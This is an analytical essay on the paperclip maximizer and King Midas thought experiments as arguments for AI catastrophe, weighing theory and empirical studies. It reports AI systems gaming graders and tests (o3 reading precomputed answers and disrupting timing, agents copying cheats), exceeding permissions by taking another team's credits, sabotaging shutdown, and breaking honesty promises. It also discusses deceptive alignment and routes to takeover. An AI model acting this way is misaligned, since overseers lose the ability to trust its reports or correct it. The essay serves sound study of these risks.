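| How the agents get their goals | Probability of preferring to stay on |
|---|---|
| Independent random rewards for four outcomes | 75% |
| The same rewards, but chance picks the outcome after staying on | 50% |
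| Independent random rewards, with five states in Dreamland | 37.5% |
| Training succeeds for nine agents in ten, and the tenth has random rewards | 7.5% |

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so real goals are not random. Thorstad illustrates this with a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values of the two outcomes would turn this person into a robber, but that doesn't mean they could easily have become one. Adding the many other ways to harm her, such as blackmail, to the list of options doesn't make harm any more likely.

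However, training might not remove the preference for power so easily. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that power often helps an AI earn rewards, so punishing the AI whenever people catch it seeking power could teach it to seek power without being caught. Developers might then believe they had succeeded with nine agents in ten when the true number was much lower.

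### From useful to catastrophic

Even if staying on is useful for most goals, it doesn't follow that most agents would harm people to stay on. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument needs the third claim. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from other agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also concludes that the argument from instrumental goals needs substantial additional assumptions.

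Gallow finds that random desires do favour choices that leave more choices open later, but this is not the same as favouring survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires is much more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. It is also unclear whether killing everyone would leave an AI with more choices, since other people and agents create many of the decisions an agent faces. And an option can be more likely than others but still unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

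Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the premise without assuming that an agent collects rewards from states. Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in at least some sense, but that we often cannot tell which option gives an agent more power unless we know its goals. For instance, money may give more power than scientific knowledge to one agent and less to another. Predictions work better for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If Tarsney is right, premise 3 is most useful for prediction when something close to premise 4 is already true.

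### Overcoming resistance

Bostrom supports premise 4 by suggesting that a superintelligence would plan better than people and could invent technologies they lack. Even if it could communicate only by text from an isolated computer, it might persuade its handlers to let it out. The Alignment Forum entry relies mainly on an intelligence explosion, in which the AI repeatedly improves its intelligence because this helps it make more paperclips. It also describes how a less intelligent AI could take over without such an explosion, using some relatively narrow trick, if society became automated enough.

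But intelligence alone does not give an AI power. To make paperclips on this scale, it needs mines, factories and electricity, all of which people control at first. A company would probably test the AI on less important work before giving it control of a steelworks, and would not give it that control if it had destroyed company property to get wire. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but can do nothing else.

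Tests would catch a clumsy maximizer but might miss one that understood them. An AI that could outwit everyone might realise that it would make more paperclips in the long run by behaving well until it controlled the steelworks. This reply assumes the capability in question, so it shows only that premise 4 could be true. Whether it will be true depends partly on how quickly AI improves and how much control people hand over before they have good reason to trust a system. Bostrom thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, which would leave little time for tests.

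### Leaving out human welfare

The fifth premise does not require the AI to dislike people. *If Anyone Builds It* describes the danger as indifference, and the Alignment Forum entry quotes a well-known remark that people are made of atoms the AI can use for something else.

Thorstad doubts that an AI able to understand human language would be so indifferent. He gave the language model GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons, although the instruction had not mentioned any. This is evidence that a model can recognise considerations that people leave out of its instructions, but it is weaker evidence about what an AI would do if it controlled a laboratory, because the model had nothing at stake in answering a hypothetical question.

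Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that even AIs that want power may not want it enough to seek our extinction. Nation-states seek power but don't destroy all their competitors, perhaps partly because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

Whether giving human survival a little weight is enough to protect it depends on premise 2. Suppose that an AI values each paperclip at 1 and the survival of humanity at a trillion. If every further paperclip is worth as much as the last, the AI will sacrifice humanity for more than a trillion paperclips. But if paperclips lose value as they accumulate, so that their total value never exceeds a million, it will never make that trade. So the argument can work without premise 5 if the AI cares about people a little but values paperclips without limit.

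### Tests of language models

If premise 3 is true of real systems, AI agents with ordinary tasks should sometimes take resources they were told to leave alone, or resist being switched off. In one of the first direct tests, *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues tested whether language models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko describe this test as narrow and say it measures a mixture of what models can do and what they tend to do.

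In another 2025 study, researchers at Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems and found that some often sabotaged attempts to shut them down. A follow-up analysis attributed much of the sabotage to ambiguous instructions. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that the rates also differed between companies' models and were highest for xAI's Grok 4, and infers that particular training choices produce the behaviour. This counts against treating the goals of real systems as if they were drawn at random.

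Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid ambiguity and dramatic threats. They gave AI agents seven ordinary computing jobs, each with an official method and a shortcut. In one, the agent has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It can scale the service down and request more money, or take credits from another team without the required approval. In other tasks, it can tamper with shutdown controls or leave hidden notes for its future sessions. They ran ten models three times on eight variants of each task, for a total of 1,680 runs.

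The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. In the basic variant, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official method, so that the agents could not finish without the shortcut, they took it in 37 of 210. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. In the variants whose rules permitted the shortcut, agents used it 7.6 percentage points more often when it was useful than when it was not.

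The last result supports a modest form of premise 3, because agents took the shortcut more often when it helped. It doesn't show that most goals would have this effect, since each task came with its own fixed goal. The results also count against premise 2 for these models. Even with the official method blocked, they didn't take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs, although they usually failed the task as a result. In one such run, GPT-5.5 reported the budget shortfall and left the job unfinished. In the same situation, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort it out later.

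The study also bears on Müller and Cannon's objection to premise 1. The researchers reviewed the 86 runs and confirmed that the agent had used the shortcut to complete its task in 83. In 69 of those, it had opened the relevant policy before acting. Access to a rule therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, though the researchers did not test how well the agents understood what they opened. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4, as did an approved way to report the problem.

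The models may have behaved well because they suspected a test. The researchers found only 11 runs in which a model clearly expressed this suspicion, but they could not detect unexpressed suspicions. The tasks were also short and ran in closed test environments, where no shortcut could give an agent much power. In earlier tests, models could disable oversight and acquire resources when researchers prompted or equipped them to do so, which is some evidence that they have relevant abilities. But if Tarsney is right that power-seeking is easiest to predict when near-absolute power is within reach, low rates of misbehavior on tasks like these are weak evidence of how an AI in the paperclip maximizer's position would act.

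## The King Midas story written out as an argument

A god offers King Midas a wish, and he asks that everything he touches turn to gold. The god agrees, and Midas enjoys his new power until his food and drink turn to gold. In some versions he starves, but in the Roman poet Ovid's version he begs the god to take the gift back, and the god tells him to wash it off in a river.

In the Midas story, someone asks for the wrong thing, gets it, and finds out too late what they left out. Unlike the paperclip maximizer story, it doesn't require an AI to defeat everyone who tries to stop it.

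### From magic wishes to machines

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, compared automation to tales of this kind. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, does not mention Midas but retells W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". A man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards he learns that the machinery at a factory has killed his son, and that the company is sending him £200 as consolation. Wiener thought many such tales assume that magic is literal-minded. (His example of the genie and the fisherman fits less well, since that genie has simply vowed to kill the man who frees him.)

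Wiener expected the same trouble from machines. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, he may go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learns to fight a nuclear war would have to practise on a war game, because nobody has enough experience of real nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive.

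Wiener was especially worried about speed. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before he can find the spell to stop it. Wiener also compared people in charge of fast machines to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because their bodies don't tell them what position they are in. Similarly, an off switch doesn't help someone who learns too late that they should press it. Wiener wrote that if we can't stop a machine in time, we need to be certain beforehand that we have given it the purpose "which we really desire".

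In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell applies the Midas story to AI. He argues that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often set the other variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be very bad. Russell calls this the old story of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice or King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* explains that he also argues a capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources, the instrumental goals discussed in connection with the paperclip maximizer.

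### Four premises

Wiener and Russell together supply the following argument:

1. The objective that people state for a machine leaves out something they value.
2. The machine optimizes the stated objective.
3. Strong optimization of an incomplete objective pushes the things it leaves out to extremes.
4. People cannot stop the machine or undo the result in time.
5. So people lose something they value, and the loss may be very large.

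The myth supports only the first premise. A reader who hears the wish and doesn't think of food until the story mentions it learns from their own oversight how easily people leave things out. This shows that people can make such omissions, not that they always will. Russell gives a more general reason to accept the premise, which is that objectives are hard to specify completely and correctly, and become harder to specify as people use AI for more of what they do in the real world.

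The myth only illustrates the other premises, and not always well. The storyteller decides that the wish will come true to the letter, so the story is no evidence that machines work that way. In Ovid's version, the god understands the mistake, since he is sorry that Midas did not ask for something better, but he grants the wish anyway. Midas's touch also doesn't optimize anything. It follows a rule without exceptions but doesn't search for ways to make more gold, so Wiener's bottle factory illustrates premise 3 better. The two versions differ on premise 4, since Midas dies in one and recovers in the other.

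### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Russell says that optimization will "often" push the omitted variables to extremes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which such optimization always makes people worse off. In its model, a person can change the world only through a robot. The world is described by L attributes, and the person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.

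The person gives the robot a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what the person wants but leaves part of it out. The proxy depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot then keeps raising the world's score on the proxy until it gets as close as it can to the maximum.

If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest value. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The robot could then reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an included attribute, so the process would not have settled.

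Whether this is a disaster depends on two further conditions. First, it must be impossible to keep changing the world in one direction forever without reaching a state that is either impossible or very bad. (Mathematically, for any level of value u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Given the first condition, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that for any level of value, however low, the robot will eventually push the person below it if the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. This is true whichever attributes the person puts in the proxy and however the robot optimizes it.

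They also give a simpler test, and passing it is enough to meet the first condition in many cases. The test uses an attribute's sensitivity, which is the value of a little more of the attribute divided by the resources it uses up. If sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, trade-offs that are worthwhile at first eventually become harmful.

One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they tell the system to optimize only the first two, which are easier to measure. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same eventually happens whichever two attributes the system optimizes.

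### Houses and parks

A smaller example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose a town has 100 hectares of land, with x hectares of housing and y hectares of park, and any land left over is waste ground. The true value of the arrangement is

ln x + ln y, where x + y ≤ 100

Because of the logarithms, each extra hectare of housing or park is worth less than the one before. The town starts with 20 hectares of each. The council forgets about the parks and tells a machine to maximize x, and the machine builds on the waste ground first.

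| Housing (x) | Park (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 5.99 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 |

The incomplete objective works well until the waste ground runs out. At that point another hectare of housing is worth about 1/80, but the hectare of park it replaces is worth about 1/20, so the town loses about four times what it gains. Once less than about 4.2 hectares of park remain, the town is worse off than it was at the start. As y approaches zero, the value to the town falls without limit while the machine's score keeps rising.

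Suppose the machine must keep at least 20 hectares of park. It stops at (80, 20), and the value stays at 7.38 instead of collapsing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute as it is, and the proxy correctly values the others at those fixed levels, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But a council that had forgotten the parks would not have thought to protect them, so a machine would have to avoid affecting a large number of things that nobody had listed.

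The collapse also depends on the two conditions. If 10 hectares of the park are too steep to build on, the machine stops at (90, 10), where the value is 6.80. This is worse than 7.38 but better than the 5.99 the town started with. If the true value is instead x + y, a hectare of housing always makes up for a lost hectare of park, so replacing the park loses no value. The theorem therefore covers only incomplete objectives where the omitted thing competes for resources, can fall very low, and becomes more important as it gets scarcer. Food, clean air and human life all plausibly fit this description, but that needs a separate argument.

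Another remedy is to change the objective along the way. When the waste ground runs out, the council could tell the machine to maximize parks instead. The machine would turn housing back into park, and if the council stopped it at (50, 50), the town would have the best possible value, 7.82. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular corrections can guarantee improvement, but only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react, doesn't interfere with the corrections, and doesn't waste what people value. In the example, a wasteful machine might build on the park while the waste ground stood empty. If the robot might be that wasteful, the safest policy is to switch it off at once.

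This is why the argument needs premise 4. Without it, premise 3 shows only that someone should monitor the machine. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) mentions another possible response, limiting how strongly a system optimizes, and cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work as an example. Here, a limit of 80 hectares of housing would have been enough.

An objective can also go wrong without leaving anything out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward, M, for reaching its final goal but must then spend a very long time elsewhere before it can try again. If the designers mistakenly also give it M/20 for each moment at a stepping stone on the way, the agent gets a higher average reward by staying there, so it never goes on to the goal.

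### Machines that understand the wish

Premise 2 was easier to accept when machines did not understand what people meant. In 2016, researchers trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it went in circles hitting targets for points and never finished the race. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI-testing organisation METR, points out that this program did not know what the objects in the game stood for or how people meant the game to be played, so it could not have known that it was doing anything wrong.

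Language models do have this kind of knowledge. If someone told a current chatbot that they wanted everything they touched to turn to gold, it would very probably warn them about food. Such a warning is close to what Russell recommended. In Conn's *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (2016), he says that what we ask for is evidence of what we want but not "ground truth", and that a good robot would have asked Midas whether he meant to include his food, drink and relatives. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes building machines that must pursue our objectives while remaining uncertain about what they are. Such a machine also has a reason to let people switch it off, because if they want to, it has probably misunderstood them.

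OpenAI now states a similar aim. In October 2026 it revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach".

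According to a passage of the new Spec quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in the cases they did not foresee, but one that privately decides what they "really" want takes the choice away from them. A model should therefore raise the overlooked consequences and let the person decide. If Midas still wanted the golden touch after hearing what it would do to his food, the model could not replace his decision with its own guess about what he would later regret.

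If premise 2 means that machines take requests literally, the abilities of current models are good evidence against it. However, a company's description of the behaviour it wants is not evidence that its models behave that way. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

Premise 2 can also refer to the objective built into an automatic grader, rather than the request a user types. When developers train a model by reinforcement learning, such a grader often determines which of the model's attempts are rewarded. If it rewards any program that passes certain tests, training will also favour programs that pass the tests without doing the job. Explaining an essay question more clearly helps a pupil who misunderstood it, but not one who understands the subject and writes only what earns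 marks.

### Evidence of reward hacking

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how people measure success. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from the broader problem of meeting the letter of an objective but not its purpose.

METR found many cases while testing OpenAI's model o3 on programming and research tasks. One task was to write fast code, whose output a scoring program would compare with a known correct answer. o3 wrote code that found the answer the scorer had already worked out and returned it instead of doing the calculation. The code also stopped the scorer from measuring the time properly. When METR asked whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10.

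Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. When METR presented that task as helping scientists with work that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts. But METR found reward hacking in only 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks, compared with every run on one task from another set, where the model could see the whole scoring function.

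Other results also suggest that training is at least partly responsible. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that the model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6 per cent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version of it with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. The survey calls this evidence suggestive and warns against pooling rates from different tests.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models unseen programming problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find the answer anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. They searched the project's history for the official fix, and some also looked through the rest of the file system for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. Gui thinks they learned this shortcut in training environments where the answers did leak. Since searching could not succeed here, it looks more like a habit than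 a calculated way to score points.

Some tests separate a faulty objective from a misunderstanding less clearly. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put language models in simple grid worlds where they could see their reward but not a separate measure of safety. The models scored well on reward and badly on safety. But a model may have missed the safety goal because it had no way to know about it, and some of the behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task.

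A model that serves its developers and a model that serves its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor.

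They used versions of o3 saved partway through training, before any safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. So the late version followed the grader more than the leadership, and reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened this tendency. This is the clearest evidence for the second reading of premise 2, although it doesn't show how a released model would behave after safety training.

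### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's surroundings also matter. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The agents had instructions not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

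Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that were not given it. Once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too.

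The agents had read the rule, so they had not misread the request in the ordinary sense. But when a teammate's cheat was accepted, an agent might have concluded that the people in charge no longer minded. Vaid thinks this explains part of the result, and agents often gave the acceptance as their reason. If this is right, some agents were trying to work out what people wanted, as the Model Spec recommends, and got it wrong.

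This can't be the whole explanation, because many agents copied cheats even when the record showed clear disapproval of them. When agents could read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat, 68 per cent still copied it, compared with 96 per cent when that line was absent. Agents could also learn from the cheat how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, so they may have copied it simply because it worked.

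Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Even with gpt-5.6-luna, none of 3,055 agents cheated on one of the two problems that Vaid gave to networks of 256 agents. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks with one faulty test. So premise 2 is true of some current systems in some circumstances, but not of capable AI in general.

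These cases are also much less serious than the catastrophe in the argument's conclusion. The agents gave people a bad program instead of a good one or an honest report, and people could throw the program away. METR describes the cheating it saw as relatively benign and easy to notice. For a catastrophe to happen, the system would have to affect something much more valuable, and nobody could be able to correct it.

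But some of Vaid's results are relevant to how easily people could correct it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats in the record also cheated. Warnings worked much better if they came early. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test before anyone had labelled the cheat, 20 per cent of agents cheated. When the same warning came after the cheat had been accepted into the record, 82 per cent still cheated.

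## Do the AI stories teach more than their arguments?

If Norton is right, the stories of the paperclip maximizer and King Midas support their conclusions exactly as well as the written-out arguments do. Those arguments support only modest conclusions about what a very capable AI could do and what happens when a machine optimizes certain incomplete objectives. Someone who is sure after reading either story that AI will destroy us must be relying on something besides the argument, and Norton would suspect the story's vividness.

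The elimination thesis seems right about the paperclips, which are a clear case of an irrelevant particular. According to the AI Alignment Forum's entry, the original story used them because nobody was likely to build such a machine and because paperclips stir no strong feelings, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Brown and Gendler would have to find something else in the stories that the arguments leave out.

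### Is there a law to see?

To be Platonic in Brown's sense, a thought experiment must refute one theory and replace it with another. On Brown's account, Galileo's does both, since his readers also learn how bodies fall. Bostrom's paperclip story is aimed at the belief that anything intelligent enough would also have good aims. If the story refutes this belief, readers learn only that an intelligent thing might have bad aims, not what any AI will want.

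Even the refutation is open to dispute. Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine able to reflect on everything else would never question its goal. Being able to picture such a machine doesn't answer them, because people can also picture Norton's impossible motor and generator.

The Midas story refutes the idea that getting exactly what you ask for can't hurt you. It doesn't reveal a law that strongly optimizing an incomplete objective leaves people worse off, which in Brown's notation would be N(F, G), where F is the optimizing and G is the loss. There is no such law, because the town that could not build on its steepest parkland had a machine with an incomplete objective and still ended up better off than it started. The claim is true under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions, but then it is a theorem they proved from definitions, so nobody needs to perceive it.

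Readers also seem to perceive opposite things. The Alignment Forum's entry acknowledges that some people find it intuitive that something so smart shouldn't want anything as stupid as paperclips. Other readers find it just as obvious that the machine would never stop. Brown claims only that a few thought experiments reveal laws, so this disagreement isn't a problem for him, but it does mean that his theory gives no extra support to the two AI stories.

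### Misers, servants and superhuman machines

Gendler's view is more promising because it doesn't require a law. It requires a premise that readers can justifiably accept about the imagined case but not in general form, and readers with enough relevant experience to judge the case reliably.

One candidate is the premise that a very capable AI could have a worthless goal. Stated generally, the premise covers every goal and every level of intelligence, and a cautious reader may not know whether to accept it. But most people have heard of a miser who manages money brilliantly and does nothing with it except count it. The example makes it easier to accept that skill in getting something doesn't make the thing worth having. However, a miser also cares about food and health, and probably likes somebody. Nobody has met a person with exactly one goal, so misers support the claim that a clever agent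 can have a worthless main goal, but not the claim that it can care about nothing else.

Experience is a better guide to the Midas story. People have dealt with officials who apply a rule where it makes no sense, builders who follow a plan even where it has a misprint, and computers that delete exactly the file the user named. The story can also teach readers something about themselves. A reader may doubt that people's stated objectives generally leave things out, then hear Midas's wish, fail to foresee that his food will turn to gold, and realise that they would have made the same mistake. This is the best support for Gendler's view in either story, because the reader didn't know beforehand that they would make that mistake.

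Norton has a good reply, though. The reader tried to find the flaw in a wish and failed, and that failure is an observation. The story has served as a small real experiment on the reader, and its result can be an ordinary premise in an argument. The experiment also works only once on each reader, and most people already know how the story ends.

No comparable experience supports the premise that the paperclip maximizer could overcome everyone who resisted it. The closest is probably playing chess against a computer, where you can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat you. But both sides in chess start with the same pieces, whereas an AI starts with whatever machines and money people have given it. Someone who imagines the AI's victory in detail is probably imagining a clever human or a film villain.

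A defender can reply that readers can predict what a superhuman machine would do without imagining what it is like. They can predict a chess program by asking which move would win, and the paperclip maximizer by asking what would produce more paperclips. The story therefore requires only knowledge of goals and means, which everyone uses every day. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recommends a similar way of thinking in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), where he tries to predict what future AI systems will be like. Extrapolating from current systems misses abilities that appear only in bigger systems, and comparing AI with people risks treating it as too human. So he adds an "optimization anchor", which means treating the system as a perfect optimizer and asking what it would do.

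This reply removes the need for special experience, but it also supports Norton's view that thought experiments are arguments. "It wants paperclips, and steel makes paperclips, so it will want steel" is an inference that works for any goal and any means, and the image of the factory adds nothing to it. The inference assumes that the machine has something like a single goal, but Steinhardt doubts that discrete notions such as "goals" and "objectives" will map cleanly onto real systems.

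Readers' experience may be more useful for thinking about the AI that companies have built. In the comments on Steinhardt's post, one reader called the fear of anthropomorphising AI a ridiculous blind spot, and expected AI to absorb human values by learning from records of human life. Another answered that tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, can make a neural network confidently misidentify it, which suggests that something alien is going on inside. A third cited an experiment in which people did better than chance at classifying some altered images that looked like noise. Steinhardt worried that humanity is only one example of an intelligent species, and that people already rely on it without noticing. If the first reader is even partly right, knowing some literal-minded or corner-cutting employees is fair preparation for thinking about a language model, but poor preparation for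 thinking about Bostrom's machine, which need not have human motives.

### Changing the details

Both AI stories end in disaster, and turning Dennett and Hofstadter's knobs shows which details that verdict depends on.

Giving the AI a nobler goal than making paperclips hardly helps. In the AI Alignment Forum entry's examples, an AI with the goal of eliminating cancer could do so by vaporizing everyone. One with the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, might turn all available matter into computer processors. One that used smiles as a measure of happiness might rearrange people's faces, or fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Midas would likewise still be in trouble if his touch turned everything to bread instead of gold, because he would have nothing to drink.

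The size of the request matters much more than the thing requested. An AI that wants one box of paperclips by Friday is far less frightening, as long as it doesn't keep checking its count forever. If Midas could turn only one boulder to gold, he would be rich and still able to eat. The damage comes from asking for "as many as possible" or "everything I touch", but these words are easy to overlook because paperclips and gold are more memorable.

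Capability matters too. A paperclip maximizer with the talents of an average office manager would soon lose its job. The disputed cases lie between the office manager and the superintelligence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, use Microsoft as an example of something in the middle. Nobody could easily shut the company down, but it couldn't easily take over the world either. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which people can notice problems and correct them. (The three founded the AI company Mechanize and were answering critics who say that its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the matter.)

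Barnett and colleagues were responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which disputes that such a stage would help. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, but the methods must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough. In an appendix, they address the possibility of slow progress by imagining captive dragons. However slowly the dragons grow up, once mature they will look at each other, nod and roast their captors. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. They add that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept finding problems and fixing them.

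So changing the speed alters the verdict for some readers and not for others. Slow progress allows more tests, but the tests help only if the behaviour of weak systems is a good guide to that of strong ones. The dragon story assumes that it isn't. Collier criticised the book in *More Was Possible*, and *Contra Collier on IABIED* replied. Collier answered there that the book's scenario makes sense only if there is "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first artificial general intelligence and earlier systems. The Midas story is simpler, because if things took a day to turn to gold after Midas touched them, he could eat his dinner before it hardened and would have time to ask for help.

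If the paperclip maximizer has rivals, it is no longer obvious whether the story ends in disaster. Steinhardt points out that early thought experiments imagined one AI far more powerful than any other technology, whereas he expected many systems with a continuous range of abilities. So far he has been right, since researchers now routinely compare models from several competing companies. An AI trying to make staples would compete with the paperclip maximizer for steel, but it might not protect people, and the two might agree to share. In Vaid's experiments, AI agents often copied one another's cheating, which suggests that adding systems doesn't always add supervision.

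Letting the machine ask for clarification would save Midas, provided that he listened. It would also help with a paperclip maximizer whose goal people chose, if the AI were willing to accept a correction. It would not help in the version of the paperclip story where training produces a goal that nobody chose. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten explains the difference by comparing AI with people, who know that evolution "designed" them to have as many surviving children as possible but rarely try to. Similarly, an AI could know what its makers wanted without caring.

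Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. They think training is more like upbringing. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will predictably condemn it too. This comparison is better in some ways, but children can also learn to behave well only when a parent is watching. The models that exploited faulty graders had learned something their developers didn't intend, even though training adjusted their parameters directly.

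The knobs that change the verdict correspond closely to premises in the written-out arguments, especially those about pursuing a goal without limit and overcoming resistance. By this test, the stories contain little that isn't in the arguments. But the test is quicker than writing out an argument, and it makes some assumptions easier to notice. For example, the premise "It could overcome anyone who tried to stop it" doesn't immediately bring to mind other AI systems that might resist it.

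### Stories as a source of hypotheses

People who disagree about the value of these stories often want different things from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that few would object to using thought experiments for illustration or teaching, but that using them to investigate reality is controversial. Stuart argues in *How Thought Experiments Increase Understanding* that knowledge may not be the most interesting thing to want from them. An AI story might show that something is possible, suggest a hypothesis, make an argument easier to remember, or support a forecast, and it could do one of these well and another badly.

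The paperclip story shows a possibility only to someone who already accepts that such a machine could exist. It has a better record as a source of hypotheses, and Steinhardt gives the clearest account of how this can work. In *ML systems will have weird failure modes*, a follow-up from the same month, he considers a model that is a perfect optimizer whose goal differs from the one its developers reward. If it acts on its own goal during training, training will change it. So it does what the developers want until training ends, and then pursues its own goal. Researchers call this deceptive alignment.

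A small calculation shows what the story assumes. Suppose the model gains 1 point in every round in which it acts on its own goal, and values a point one round later at γ times a point now, where γ is less than 1. If it acts on its goal immediately, it gets 1 point before training changes it. If it waits through T rounds of training and then acts on its goal for ever, the value is

γᵀ / (1 − γ)

For 100 rounds of training and γ = 0.99, waiting is worth about 37 points. For γ = 0.9, it is worth about 0.0003, and the model should act at once. The story therefore works only if the model discounts later rewards very little, which is why Steinhardt assumes that γ is close to 1. This makes the story a very good example for Norton of a thought experiment that contains an argument.

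Steinhardt at first found the story "pretty crazy and implausible". He decided it seemed that way mainly because the AI of the time was bad at long-term planning and at understanding its own training, and that both abilities might emerge as systems grew. He still didn't believe the story as written, because a model whose goals really matched its developers' would do just as well in training, and the story doesn't explain why training would produce a deceptive model instead. He also thought that "complex stories are almost always wrong". But he took from it a list of things to study, including how models work internally, whether they develop stable drives, and whether larger models behave worse in unfamiliar situations, though the evidence in 2022 suggested they behave better.

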